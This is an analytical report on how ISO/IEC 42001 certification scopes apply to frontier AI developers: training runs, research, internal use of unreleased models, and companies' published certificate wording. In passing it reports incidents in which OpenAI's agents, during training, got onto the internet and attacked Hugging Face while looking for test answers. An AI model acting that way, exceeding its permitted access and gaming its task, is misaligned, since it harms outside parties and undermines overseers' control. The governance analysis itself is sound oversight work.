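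Clause 9.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42006 ends with the sentence "The SoA defines the scope of certification." The SoA, or statement of applicability, is a list of controls, which is an odd way to define a scope because the list need not show what each control applies to. For example, a control on the origin of data could apply to customer uploads, to the pretraining data, or to both.

Taken literally, the sentence also conflicts with other rules. Clause 9.2.1.3 requires at least one statement of applicability per certification scope. That would make little sense if the statement and the scope were the same thing, because a scope with two statements would then have two definitions. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires the certificate to give the scope in terms of activities, products and services, which a list of controls doesn't supply.

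A more workable interpretation is that the scope on the certificate sets which activities the certification covers, and the statement of applicability sets the measures the company applies to them. A note to clause 3.26 of ISO/IEC 42001 supports this by requiring the statement to reflect all the risks the organisation has identified and the controls for each. If the developer links each risk to a process, a reader can tell from the statement whether the developer considered its training runs. An entry such as "theft of model weights during pretraining" would be good evidence that it did.

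A certificate may give the version number of the statement of applicability, such as version 3, but not its contents. Someone who wants to know whether a certificate covers training should ask for the statement and read both the reasons for excluding controls and the risks that the included controls address. A developer could list all 38 controls in Annex A and apply them only to its chat service.

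### When these limits began to apply

There appears to be no worldwide date by which certification bodies had to comply with ISO/IEC 42006. Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 had begun in some countries before that standard came out in July 2025. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* gives 17 February 2025 as the programme's starting date.

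Countries then adopted the new rulebook, ISO/IEC 42006, at different times. Canada accredited its first certification body, MHM Advisory, using a draft. According to Sartoretto, MHM was moving to the final text in September 2025, and all new applicants would be assessed against that text from the start. Accredia told Italian certification bodies on 19 February 2026 that they had to satisfy ISO/IEC 42006 to gain accreditation. India's checklist dates from April 2026. ANAB lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its accreditation documents but gives no deadline.

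Certification bodies often get a common timetable when their rules change. ANSI describes a fixed deadline for moving to the new edition of the information security counterpart to ISO/IEC 42006. In October 2025, the Global Accreditation Cooperation's *Bangkok 2025 Approved GA02 Resolutions* (2025) listed planned transition documents for ISO 9001 (quality management), ISO 14001 (environmental management) and ISO/IEC 17024 (certification of people). ISO/IEC 42006 had no earlier edition to replace, which may be why its introduction was less orderly.

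ISO/IEC 42006 normally requires people who lead audits to have experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Under a transitional rule that lasts until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication, three information security audits are enough. The person who decides whether pretraining is a "significant process" may therefore have taken part in very few audits of AI developers.

A certification body that issued a certificate in early 2025 may have approved the scope without applying clause 9.1.3, though it would still have had to avoid misleading wording and judge whether the scope was appropriate. For a later certificate, the date alone doesn't show which rules the certification body used, so a reader would have to ask.

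### The precedent of design work under ISO 9001

A similar argument about design arose in quality management. Until 2000, a manufacturer could be certified to ISO 9002, which covered production, installation and servicing but not design. ISO then merged ISO 9002 into ISO 9001, so companies that did no design work needed a way to exclude the design requirements.

Clause 4.3 of ISO 9001:2015 lets a company treat a requirement as not applicable only if this does not affect its ability or responsibility to ensure that its products and services conform, and the company must justify the decision in its scope. A workshop that makes parts to customers' drawings can leave out design, but a company that designs the parts it sells cannot, because its design work affects whether they conform. A new edition appeared in 2026, and UKAS's *Technical Bulletins* include one on the transition.

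A company that builds a service on someone else's model resembles the workshop. A frontier developer that trains the model it sells resembles the company with its own designers, so it should not be able to leave pretraining out of its scope. The analogy doesn't extend to capability research with no product or to purely internal models, since ISO 9001 is about what reaches the customer.

ISO/IEC 42001 has a weaker version of this safeguard. Its clause 4.3 has no test linking an exclusion to the company's responsibility for its products. The standard also puts its detailed provisions on developing an AI system in Annex A, where exclusions are allowed, whereas ISO 9001 puts design and development among its main requirements. The nearest equivalent to the ISO 9001 test is in clause 9.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42006, which is addressed to the certification body, so a developer that reads only ISO/IEC 42001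 will not see it.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 explicitly requires a certification body that bases its own management system on ISO 9001 to include the design and development of its certification services in that system. A comparable rule for AI developers, requiring any scope that includes a model to include its training, would have settled whether certification covers pretraining. Sartoretto reports, as a lesson from Canada's pilot, that ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general and should be paired with schemes that add testable criteria where risks are higher.

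### Three boundaries for one developer

The hypothetical 1,500-person developer could reasonably consider three scope boundaries. In the table, we assume that the training department also does the further training and testing on days 91 to 210.

| Boundary | Staff inside | Staff outside | Work outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product staff only | 500 (33%) | 1,000 | Pretraining, further training, testing, research, and internal use by other departments |
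| Product and training | 900 (60%) | 600 | Research, including models that researchers train, and internal use by research and other staff |
| Whole company | 1,500 (100%) | None | Any activity that the scope's wording omits |

If the boundary includes **product staff only**, the certificate covers none of the training before release on day 211. It may cover some internal use, because the 500 product staff can use the unreleased model from day 91. But if the scope is worded as "provision of the chat service", it covers their use only when they are working on that service. It would not cover a product engineer asking the model to analyse a research result, even though the engineer is one of the staff within the boundary. This boundary is the hardest of the three to defend under clause 9.1.3, and it depends on the auditor accepting the training department as an internal supplier.

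Adding the **training** department brings in the 90-day pretraining run and the 120 days of further training and testing. The scope now includes the main processes that produce the model on sale, so a certification body would have little basis for demanding more. It still leaves out the 400 researchers and any models they train. If the research department trained a large model that was never meant for release, this certificate would not cover it, even if the work ran on the same processors the training department uses. The boundary also depends on the organisation chart. If the developer moved 100 people from training to research, the staff covered would fall from 900 to 800, even if everyone kept doing the same work. The developer would have to tell its certification body about the move, but the certificate's wording might not need to change.

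A boundary around the **whole company** makes the chief executive top management and includes every department, but some activities may still fall outside the scope. If the scope reads "provision of AI services by the company", all 1,500 people work for the certified organisation, but capability research and the internal use of unreleased models are arguably not covered. A company-wide boundary would also exclude an outside testing partner like the one in Anthropic's incidents, though the developer would have to assess the interface with it. AI agents that run without a person prompting them don't appear in a headcount, so a scope that lists departments and sites should also name the automated use of models if the developer means to include it.

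## Reading the certificates that developers publish

Outsiders cannot see exactly which activities a developer included in its management system. The certificate describes the scope in a sentence or two, and many companies publish only a summary of that description. OpenAI's summary implies that its management system covers the training of the models it sells. The public statements of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon do not make clear whether theirs do, and none of the five companies mentions capability research or the use of unreleased models.

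### What to look for on a certificate

A certificate often fits on one page. Someone who wants to know whether it covers work before release can go through it in eight steps:

1. Identify the legal entity that holds the certificate, and find out whether that entity trains the models.
2. Compare the listed sites with the places where training and research staff work.
3. List the products, services and models in the scope.
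4. Note the roles in the scope, such as AI producer, AI provider or AI customer.
5. Find the verbs (develop, provide, use) and check what each one applies to.
6. Note the version and date of the statement of applicability, and ask for a copy.
7. Check which certification body issued the certificate, and who accredited that body.
8. Check the dates, then confirm with the certification body that the certificate is still valid.

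The entity and the sites matter because a developer may consist of several companies. CIS (2026), an Austrian certification body, named two companies on one certificate, Semantic Web Company in Vienna and Ontotext in Sofia, which trade together as Graphwise. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) reproduces a rule that the certification body must have an enforceable agreement with its client covering all the sites within the scope. If a developer's training team works for a subsidiary or in an office that is missing from the certificate, a reader should ask whether the agreement covers it. The list of sites is less informative about where the computing happens, because a developer can train its models in another company's data centre.

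Searching certificates for the word "development" can mislead, because the word may refer to developing something other than AI. In April 2026, the certification body LL-C (2026) certified Auditdata, a Danish company, for "Use of Artificial Intelligence to support software development, operation, and continual improvement of products". Here Auditdata is developing software and using AI to support that work. The scope also includes using AI "for internal organizational processes", so a certificate can name internal use in a few words. Nothing in the wording suggests that Auditdata has unreleased models of its own.

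The role named in a certificate's scope can be more informative than the verb. Schellman quotes the ISO/IEC 22989 definition of an AI producer, which refers to organisations that build and deploy "products or services that use one or more AI system". Schellman explains that this includes organisations that train AI products and services, and gives the creators of models and datasets as examples. A scope that names the producer role therefore suggests that training is covered. It is weaker evidence that research is covered, because the definition is about products and services. Internal use would fit best under the role of AI customer.

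The statement of applicability is usually older than the certificate. The gap is 28 days for Auditdata, 139 days on A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the software company Automation Anywhere, and 181 days on the certificate from CIS. The hypothetical developer could start and finish its 90-day pretraining run within either of the longer gaps. The statement can still apply to that run if it describes kinds of work instead of particular models, but checking this requires reading the statement. The certificate may also have its own version number. Automation Anywhere's certificate is version 1.0, and its statement is version 1.2.

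CEPA, an American policy institute, reports that in January 2026 BSI became the first certification body that UKAS accredited for this standard. A British company's earlier certificate may therefore come from a body that was accredited in another country or not accredited at all. A downloaded certificate may also be out of date. CIS records current validity only in its online register, and LL-C prints a code on its certificates that readers can check on its website.

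### ServiceNow's scope, word by word

Four labels are enough to record what a scope shows about an activity. The activity is *named* if the wording refers to it directly, *implied* if the wording would make little sense without it, *excluded* if the wording rules it out, and *undeterminable* if the wording leaves open whether it is covered.

ServiceNow, an American business software company, described the scope of its certification in unusual detail in a footnote to its announcement. The certification is "limited to" the AI management system that supports ServiceNow AI. This product family includes agents, tools and utilities that use "internally developed and third-party AI models" to automate work in the company's software. ServiceNow is certified as an AI producer and AI provider, under version 1.0 of its statement of applicability, dated 22 August 2025.

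**Training** is implied for the models that ServiceNow develops itself, because ServiceNow names the producer role, which would be odd if nobody within the scope produced anything. The phrase "internally developed" isn't enough to prove this, since it describes where the models come from, and a provider could receive finished models from another department of the same company. The training of third-party models is outside the scope because other companies carried it out.

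Capability research is excluded unless it supports ServiceNow AI. Without the words "limited to", a reader could take the product family as an example of what the system covers.

**Internal use** is partly excluded because the scope doesn't include the role of AI customer. ServiceNow says in the same announcement that it governs its AI with its own AI Control Tower product, and this use probably counts as support for ServiceNow AI. If ServiceNow's finance staff used an unreleased model to draft a budget, that use would fall outside the scope.

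### How to obtain an unpublished scope

Few companies publish this much, but an outsider does not have to rely on a company's summary. Clause 8.1.2 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certification body to give certain information to anyone who asks, including the status of a given certification and, for a specific client, its name, the standard it is certified to, the scope of the certification, and its city and country.

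In exceptional cases, the clause lets the client, here the developer, ask the certification body to limit access to some information, for example for security reasons. Because the developer has to request the restriction, anyone who is refused information can ask the developer whether it did so and why. If neither the developer nor the certification body gives a reason, that person can complain to the certification body and then to its accreditation body.

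Under clause 8.1.2, an outsider can obtain the wording of the scope, but the developer decides whether to share the statement of applicability and the audit report. Microsoft is relatively open. According to its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*, its Service Trust Portal provides the certificate and audit report for Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Checking a public register may make it unnecessary to write to the certification body. Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* lets visitors search by company, certificate number and standard. It is a good place to start for Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle, since Schellman certified all three. Google refers readers to IAF CertSearch, an international database of certificates. If the register gives only the company and the standard, the request to the certification body should ask for the full scope wording, because a reply that the company is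 "certified to ISO/IEC 42001" would only repeat what the register shows.

### Anthropic

Anthropic (2025) announced its certification on 13 January 2025, naming Schellman as the certification body and ANAB as Schellman's accreditor. The announcement describes the management system as including policies for ensuring that AI systems are "designed, developed, and deployed" responsibly, but this does not establish which AI systems or teams the certificate covers. For the certificate itself, the announcement refers readers to the company's Trust Center.

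Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its credentials on a help page about certifications. The page opens with a statement that it is about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API (the interface through which other companies' software uses Anthropic's models), and a direction to a different page for users of consumer products. This statement describes the subject of the page, not the scope of the certificate, which could be wider than the commercial products or could cover only some of them.

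The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) adds the name of the legal entity but doesn't give the certificate's scope. Its ISO/IEC 42001 entry is dated 21 October 2025, nine months after the announcement, so Schellman must have first issued the certificate before then.

In another document, Anthropic lists the certification among its safety measures, directly after pre-deployment testing, and describes such certifications as independent validation of its "risk frameworks". This hints at a wider scope, since Anthropic seems to consider the certificate relevant to the risks of its models in general. But it is weak evidence, because a company has an interest in presenting its certificate as broadly as it can.

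Anthropic's public statements therefore don't show whether its certification covers training runs, research or internal use of unreleased models. A single line on the certificate might be enough to answer this. On the usual three-year cycle, the certification announced in January 2025 would last until about January 2028, and Anthropic could have widened or narrowed its scope at any audit since the announcement.

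### OpenAI

OpenAI has published more informative wording. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* says the company maintains an ISO/IEC 42001 management system for its "consumer and business AI products and models" and gives its roles as AI producer and AI provider. The page also displays an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge, and CEPA lists OpenAI among the certificate holders. This evidence matters because a company could maintain a system that follows the standard without having it certified. The page doesn't name the certification body or give the dates or the version of the statement of applicability.

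The words "models" and "AI producer" imply that the system covers training runs for models that go into OpenAI's products, because producing a model normally involves training it.

Whether the system covers research depends on whether "consumer and business" describes only "products" or also "models". If it describes both, the system covers only models meant for consumers or businesses. That would exclude the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it. If it describes only "products", the system could cover every model that OpenAI makes. Even then, the wording would not clearly include an experiment that produces a finding but no lasting model.

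Readers also can't tell from the certificates whether internal use is covered. OpenAI names two roles, and neither is customer or user, which suggests that staff use of an unreleased model for their own work is not covered. But some of this use may be covered because it is also part of producing a model, as when engineers use one model to write the training code for the next.

Other OpenAI pages could make a reader doubt that the certification exists. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July 2026, shows which products are in scope for each compliance framework. Its table for enterprise products has columns for SOC 2 (an American type of audit report on security and related controls), ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701, but none for ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four ISO certifications for information security and privacy, but not ISO/IEC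 42001.

Neither omission is good evidence that OpenAI lacks the certification. The product table also has no columns for ISO/IEC 27017 and ISO/IEC 27018, although the portal lists both, so OpenAI evidently does not put every credential on every page. The portal also offers a document called "ISO SoA". Readers would need to open it to confirm that it is the statement of applicability for ISO/IEC 42001, because ISO/IEC 27001 requires a document of the same name.

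The scope of OpenAI's information security certificate, which covers the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, also doesn't show what its AI management system covers. BSI warns companies that an ISO/IEC 27001 scope does not automatically extend to AI governance and that they need a separate scope statement. OpenAI's two scopes clearly differ, since its AI management system includes consumer products.

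### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Google received its certification in 2024, and Manfra (2024) announced it on behalf of Google's cloud business in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*. Google's *ISO/IEC 42001* page now lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as certified. The certification applies to a management system, so this list is best read as the products that the system supports.

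The list includes no roles or verbs, so the phrase "Gemini (App)" doesn't show whether the certificate covers Gemini's training. Google DeepMind, a separate unit of the company, develops the models that the app uses. The certificate may cover their training if Google DeepMind is inside the boundary, but it may not if the certified organisation treats Google DeepMind as an internal supplier.

**Microsoft** is more specific about its activities. It states on its overview page that the certification confirms its ability to manage risks from the "continuous development, deployment, and operation" of Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. "Development" may not cover training here, because it can include choosing, testing and connecting a model that another company pretrained. Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reports that Copilot uses OpenAI's GPT-5 by default and offers Anthropic's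 Claude models as an option. Microsoft reviews the security and privacy of outside model providers before it integrates their models.

The word "development" is therefore better evidence that a certificate covers training at OpenAI or Anthropic, which make the models they sell, than at a company that builds products on other companies' models. An outsider has to know who trained the model before interpreting the word.

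Microsoft also uses AI agents internally to help its engineers assess and review AI products, though people make the final decisions. An auditor of the Copilot system could well come across these agents, but the report does not establish whether they run on released or unreleased models.

*Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) announced Microsoft's first two certified products. Microsoft later added Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem* puts the total at eight, including GitHub Copilot and Copilot Health. It describes the March 2026 audit of Microsoft 365 Copilot as an annual check, whereas Help Net Security calls the result a recertification. It was probably a surveillance audit, because the first certificate dates from March 2025 and a full recertification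 would not normally be due until 2028.

**Amazon Web Services (AWS)** names Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe as the services covered by the certification it announced in November 2024. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* refers readers to the certificate for the full list and describes the certification as covering its AI management process "over a specified scope of services". Bedrock gives customers access to models from several companies, including Anthropic, so its listing doesn't show whose training, if anyone's, the certificate covers. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings, but that result applies only to what was in scope.

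### The developers compared

The table applies the four labels to the companies' public wording, with ServiceNow for comparison. A certificate may be more specific than this wording, so asking the certification body could change any entry marked "undeterminable".

| Company | Operative words | Training runs | Capability research | Internal use of unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "our AI management system" | Undeterminable | Undeterminable | Undeterminable |
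| OpenAI | "consumer and business AI products and models"; producer and provider | Implied for models in products | Undeterminable | Undeterminable |
| Google | "Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace, and Gemini (App)" | Undeterminable | Undeterminable | Undeterminable |
| Microsoft | "development, deployment, and operation" of Microsoft 365 Copilot | Excluded for GPT-5 and Claude; otherwise undeterminable | Undeterminable | Undeterminable |
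| Amazon | "specified scope of services", including Bedrock | Undeterminable | Undeterminable | Undeterminable |
| ServiceNow | "limited to" the system supporting ServiceNow AI; producer and provider | Implied for its own models | Excluded unless it supports ServiceNow AI | Partly excluded |
| Meta, xAI, Mistral, Cohere and leading Chinese developers | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |

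A company marked "unchecked" may still have a certificate. Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*, a third-party profile, lists a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but the company may have other credentials. Searching the registers under each company's legal name would be a better test. CEPA also names IBM as a certificate holder but doesn't give the certificate's scope.

### What a product list leaves open

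If the hypothetical 1,500-person developer publishes a certificate for "the chat service", the certified boundary could include only its 500 product staff, the 900 people in product and training, or the whole company. The certificate would name the same product in all three cases, so readers can't conclude from it that training is outside the boundary.

There is some reason to expect a certificate's scope to include training, at least for a model that the developer makes for its own product. Certification bodies now have to ensure that the scope includes the significant processes behind the certified AI system, and pretraining is an obvious candidate. There is less reason to expect this of certificates that predate the rule, including the first ones held by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

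A product list suggests that the certificate does not cover research that contributes to no product. Training needs no separate mention if it is part of developing a listed chat service, but this kind of research would. A company that had deliberately included its research in the scope would probably say so, because a wider scope costs more and makes a better announcement. None of the five large companies makes such a claim, which is modest evidence that their certificates do not cover this research. The evidence would be stronger if it came from the certificates instead of pages written for customers.

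If the hypothetical developer adopted OpenAI's wording, its certificate might cover only some internal use of the unreleased model. During the 120 days of internal use, a training engineer might use the model to find faults in the next version of the chat service. The wording probably covers this because it is part of producing the service. If one of the 200 staff in other departments used the same model to sort invoices, the company would be acting only as a user of AI, a role the wording leaves out.

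### Why buyers favour product scopes

All these examples fit Schellman's observation that companies scope their certifications around customer-facing systems. CEPA says the certificate is valuable to "nervous corporate customers" because it shows that an outside auditor has examined how a company manages AI. BSI says AI governance is fast becoming a procurement requirement. A purchasing department deciding whether to buy Copilot needs to find Copilot on the certificate, and a scope worded as "research and training of AI models" would not help it, even if that scope covered much more of the company's work.

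Some buyers also use a supplier's certificate to support their own certification. Microsoft tells customers that they can rely on Copilot's certification for this, although an assessor must still examine how they have set Copilot up. AWS suggests that its certification may make it easier for customers to gain theirs. In both cases, customers have to check which of the services they use are in the supplier's scope.

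Companies can extend such a scope product by product. Microsoft added Copilot Studio to its existing management system, raising the number of AI systems covered from two to three. Oracle divides its certification among five management systems, for cloud AI services, health, life sciences, business applications and its NetSuite software. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* (2025) names three products in the title of the certificate's web page. A scope defined this way leaves out a research programme or an unreleased model until it becomes a product for sale.

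Buyers sometimes have a reason to care about a supplier's internal use of AI. Definely, which makes software for lawyers, tells customers that its certified controls also apply to the AI tools its own staff use. Lawyers handle confidential documents, and they would want to know if a supplier's employee could paste one into a chatbot that those controls don't cover.

That reason is much weaker for an unreleased frontier model whose users are mostly the developer's researchers and engineers, because they work on the developer's own code and data and may not use customers' documents. The people at risk may be outsiders with no contract that would let them ask for a wider scope. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for test answers, and it made no difference whether Hugging Face was a customer.

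## Checking a training run and capability research against the controls

Suppose the developer with 1,500 staff draws its boundary around the whole company, names training and research in its scope, and finds a certification body that agrees. It must then apply ISO/IEC 42001 to a 90-day pretraining run and to the work of 400 researchers. It has to produce a substantial set of records for the run, most of them useful only if they exist before day 1. But the developer decides whether anyone tests the model during the run and what result would stop the run. The standard fits research less well, because nearly all the controls refer to an AI system and some experiments never produce one.

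### Requirements, controls and guidance

ISO/IEC 42001 has binding clauses, controls that a company selects from Annex A, and an Annex B with guidance on each control, mostly in sentences with "should". ISO/IEC label Annex B normative, a word that usually marks binding text, but clause 6.1.3 only requires the company to consider the guidance. The company may modify the guidance or use its own methods, and doesn't have to justify that choice in the statement of applicability. The University of Edinburgh's *Implementation of 42001*, a set of lecture slides, notes that the life-cycle controls place requirements on the process but leave many details undefined.

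The details that sound most like safeguards for a large training run, such as approvals at various stages, change control, release criteria and the threat of model theft, are nearly all in Annex B. The controls themselves are often a single sentence. Control A.6.1.3, for example, requires the company to define and document its processes for responsible design and development. A developer can meet that requirement whether it requires four approvals or only one, at the start of the run.

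### Assessing and treating the risks of the run

Under clause 6.1.2, the developer's assessors identify risks, analyse the possible consequences for the company, individuals and societies, estimate their likelihood, and compare the results with the company's own criteria. For a pretraining run, they would record this in a risk register, which might list theft of a checkpoint, deliberately corrupted training data, and a model that is better at attacking computers than forecast.

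The company's objectives guide this search, because the clause requires it to identify risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". Annex C lists safety, security and robustness as possible objectives, but it is informative, not binding. If the company's stated objectives for its next model were accuracy and low cost, the assessors might never list a dangerous capability as a risk. If they did, they would have to consider its consequences for society.

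Clause 8.2 requires a new risk assessment "at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed or occur", but the standard doesn't define "significant". If the developer assesses its risks on one fixed date a year and doesn't count a new training run as a significant change, that date has only about a one in four chance of falling within a 90-day run. The developer would find it hard to argue that the largest run in its history wasn't a significant change. It could argue this more easily for a run of the same size as the last one, even though better training methods could make the new model much more capable.

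Under clause 6.1.3, the developer chooses how to treat each risk, determines the necessary controls, checks them against Annex A for omissions, and writes a treatment plan. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. This is the only sign-off on risk in the main clauses, and the plan can cover more than one run. Managers who approved a plan in January for all training might not have to sign anything when a run starts in June.

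Clause 8.3 then requires the developer to carry out the plan and verify that it works. If the plan relies on encrypting checkpoints, for instance, someone has to check during the run that the encryption is in place and keep a record of the result.

### Changes during the run

Engineers may change the data mixture on day 45 of a training run, or go back to an earlier checkpoint after a fault. Clause 8.1 covers these changes. The company must control planned changes, review the consequences of unintended ones, and act against any adverse effects as necessary. A log of who made each change, when and why is the natural record. Clause 6.3, "Planning of changes", concerns changes to the AI management system itself, such as a new approval procedure.

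Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning would count as an unintended change. But the clause could not have led anyone to notice the penalty, since a team can review the consequences of a mistake only after finding it.

### Assessing impact before the model has a purpose

The developer also has to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. Clause 6.1.4 begins by covering consequences of the "development, provision or use of AI systems", but the sentences that follow are narrower and refer to the system's deployment, its intended use and foreseeable misuse, and the context in which the company deploys it. When pretraining starts, the system has not been deployed, and its intended use may be as vague as "a general assistant".

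A developer could use the narrower sentences to justify waiting until it has specified a product, but the clause also mentions development, and the controls in A.5 refer to effects throughout the system's life cycle. The companion vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines a life cycle as running "from conception through retirement". Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 also gives the environmental impact of heavy computing as an example of harm from development itself. OpenAI's agents had a more direct effect on the outside world when they got onto the internet during a training run.

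On the better reading, therefore, the developer should make an outline assessment of the run and the capabilities the developer expects before day 1, and complete it when it decides the model's purpose. ISO/IEC do not set out this sequence, and an auditor might accept a single assessment after the run.

A risk assessment is due when significant changes "are proposed or occur", but an impact assessment is due only when they "are proposed to occur". Taken literally, this wording would require a new risk assessment, but not a new impact assessment, if a model turned out to have a dangerous ability that nobody planned. The difference may be an accident of drafting. The company has to consider the impact assessment in its risk assessment, so updating one without the other would make little sense.

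### Computing, people and data

The controls on resources and data fit pretraining well. Control A.4.2 requires an inventory of the resources for each stage of the life cycle and for "other AI-related activities relevant for the organization". Controls A.4.3 to A.4.6 cover data, tools, computing and people in more detail. Before day 1, the developer would record which computing clusters it will use, where they are, what software will run on them, and which of its 400 training and infrastructure staff have the necessary skills. The inventory describes computing resources but doesn't limit them, and control A.4.5 doesn't specifically require the developer to state how many operations the run will use.

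Area A.7 has five controls on data. For each source of pretraining text, the developer would record how it obtained, filtered and prepared the text, and what it knows about the text's origin. The guidance suggests also recording rights over the data, such as copyright, and whether the data is synthetic. The developer should have these records before day 1 and update them whenever the data mixture changes.

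Control A.7.4, on data quality, is harder to apply. Its guidance concentrates on supervised and semi-supervised learning, where at least some examples are labeled with the right answer. Pretraining mostly uses unlabeled text. The control still applies, but the developer has to decide for itself what data is good enough. The developer also can't do one of the suggested checks, whether the training data represents the setting in which the system will operate, until it knows what that setting is.

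In later training, a model learns by attempting tasks, which might also count as data. The task OpenAI set in May 2026 needed files the agent couldn't reach, so it would fail any sensible quality requirement. If the developer instead classes such tasks as software tools, control A.4.4 requires only that it document them.

### Objectives, requirements, design and testing

In area A.6, which covers development, control A.6.1.2 requires the developer to set objectives for responsible development and include measures to achieve them in its development work. The guidance gives the example of fairness, which would be addressed in requirements, data collection, model training and testing. A developer could treat resistance to misuse in the same way. Under control A.6.1.3, the developer also documents its development process, including any approvals it has decided to require.

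Control A.6.2.2 calls for an organization to specify requirements for a new AI system or a material enhancement of an existing one. For a general-purpose model, these might be a size, a budget, a list of languages and target scores. Annex B recommends revisiting the requirements when new information arises, and gives the example of a project that has become too expensive. It does not mention a model that has become too dangerous, which would be an equally good reason to revisit them.

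Control A.6.2.3 covers the design record. Before the run starts, this would describe the model, the learning method, the hardware and the training plan. By the end, it should describe what the team built. Under the guidance, the record also includes the security threats the developer considered, such as data poisoning and model stealing.

Tests come under control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation. The developer must document its measures and "specify criteria for their use", so it chooses the tests and when to run them. The guidance suggests a plan for evaluating the components of an AI system as well as the whole, which allows for tests on a checkpoint. But the vocabulary standard defines test data as data for assessing a "final model", which suggests that its drafters were mainly thinking of tests after training.

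The table gives the date at which each record would be most useful. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't fix these dates.

| Clause or control | Record from the run | Most useful date | Can the developer complete it before the model has an intended purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1.2, 8.2 | Risk register | Before day 1; again after a significant change | Partly, since some risks depend on the use |
| 6.1.3, 8.3 | Approved treatment plan; checks that it works | Before day 1; checks during the run | Yes, for the risks of the run itself |
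| 6.1.4, 8.4, A.5 | Impact assessment | Outline before day 1 | No, only the outline |
| 8.1 | Log of changes | As they happen | Yes |
| A.4 | Inventory of resources | Before day 1 | Yes |
| A.6.1 | Development objectives and procedures | Before day 1 | Yes |
| A.6.2.2 | Requirements | Before day 1 | Partly |
| A.6.2.3 | Design record | Before day 1; final version at day 90 | Mostly |
| A.6.2.4 | Test plan and results | Plan before day 1; results when the plan sets them | Capability tests, yes; fitness for a purpose, no |
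| A.7 | Sources, origin, quality and preparation of data | Before day 1; again after a change of data | Yes, except how well the data represents the setting of use |

### The 90-day run as a timeline

The developer could write a bare plan for the run or a fuller one. Both could conform to the standard.

| Point in the run | Records under the bare plan | What the fuller plan adds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, before day 1 | Risk register, treatment plan, inventory, data records, requirements, design, test plan | A forecast of capabilities, the results that would pause the run, and the name of the person who can pause it |
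| Day 30 checkpoint | Routine logs only, unless something significant has changed | Test results and a list of who has had access to the checkpoint |
| Day 60 checkpoint | The same | The same tests, a comparison with the forecast, and a signed decision to continue |
| Completion, day 90 | Final design record; start of testing | New risk and impact assessments before staff start using the model |

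Suppose that by day 60 the model has unexpectedly learned to find serious security flaws. Under the fuller plan, testers discover this on day 60. This is a significant change, so clause 8.2 requires a new risk assessment, and the developer can still decide what to do with the last 30 days of the run. Under the bare plan, the same change has occurred, but nobody looks for it, so the people who would have to respond don't know about it.

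They could not find out until after day 90. By then the day 60 checkpoint would have been on the company's servers for a month, and a thief who copied it would already have the ability. Testing would also overlap with internal use, which starts on day 91.

### Whether a checkpoint is an AI system

Several controls seem to depend on whether the day 30 checkpoint is an AI system or only an AI component, which ISO/IEC define as a functional element that constructs an AI system.

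A stored checkpoint is at most a component of an AI system. When testers load it and collect its answers, the checkpoint and the test setup together are, on a plain reading, an AI system for the duration of the test.

A test rig can meet the definition of an AI system. The definition requires only objectives that people set, and finding out what a model can do is such an objective. A developer might object that a test rig has no intended purpose of its own and that the "system" in the controls is the eventual product. Clause 4.1 gives this objection some support because it requires the company to consider the intended purpose of its AI systems.

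Applying the definition of an AI system to pretraining seems possible but strained. The model's predictions of the next piece of text are a kind of output, and engineers chose the objective of making them accurate, but the predictions serve only to adjust the model. The argument is much stronger for later training in which agents attempt tasks with real tools. OpenAI's agents were acting on other computers while still in training, and it would be odd to deny that they were part of an AI system.

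A draft amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), would define an "AI model" as a "model used in an AI system". This fits the distinction between a stored checkpoint and a running one. The amendment would not automatically change how ISO/IEC 42001 applies, because that standard cites the 2022 edition of the vocabulary, and under its rules only the cited edition applies.

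The answer matters less for a pretraining run if the developer is training the model for a planned AI system, because that system's life cycle has already begun and the development and data controls apply to the checkpoint as a component. It matters more when no system is planned, or when staff start using a checkpoint for other work, because the controls on deployment, logging and use could then apply to the checkpoint.

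### What the developer has to supply

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out four things that someone worried about a large training run would probably look for.

- **A level of computing or capability that triggers a review.** The nearest wording is "significant changes" in clause 8.2. Annex B also suggests that the complexity of the technology or its level of automation could be a reason for an impact assessment, but without giving a level of either.
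- **Tests during the run.** Control A.6.2.4 requires the developer to define tests and criteria for using them, but not to test a checkpoint.
- **A condition for stopping.** If a system can't meet its evaluation criteria, the guidance recommends that the company "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", which it could do without interrupting the training.
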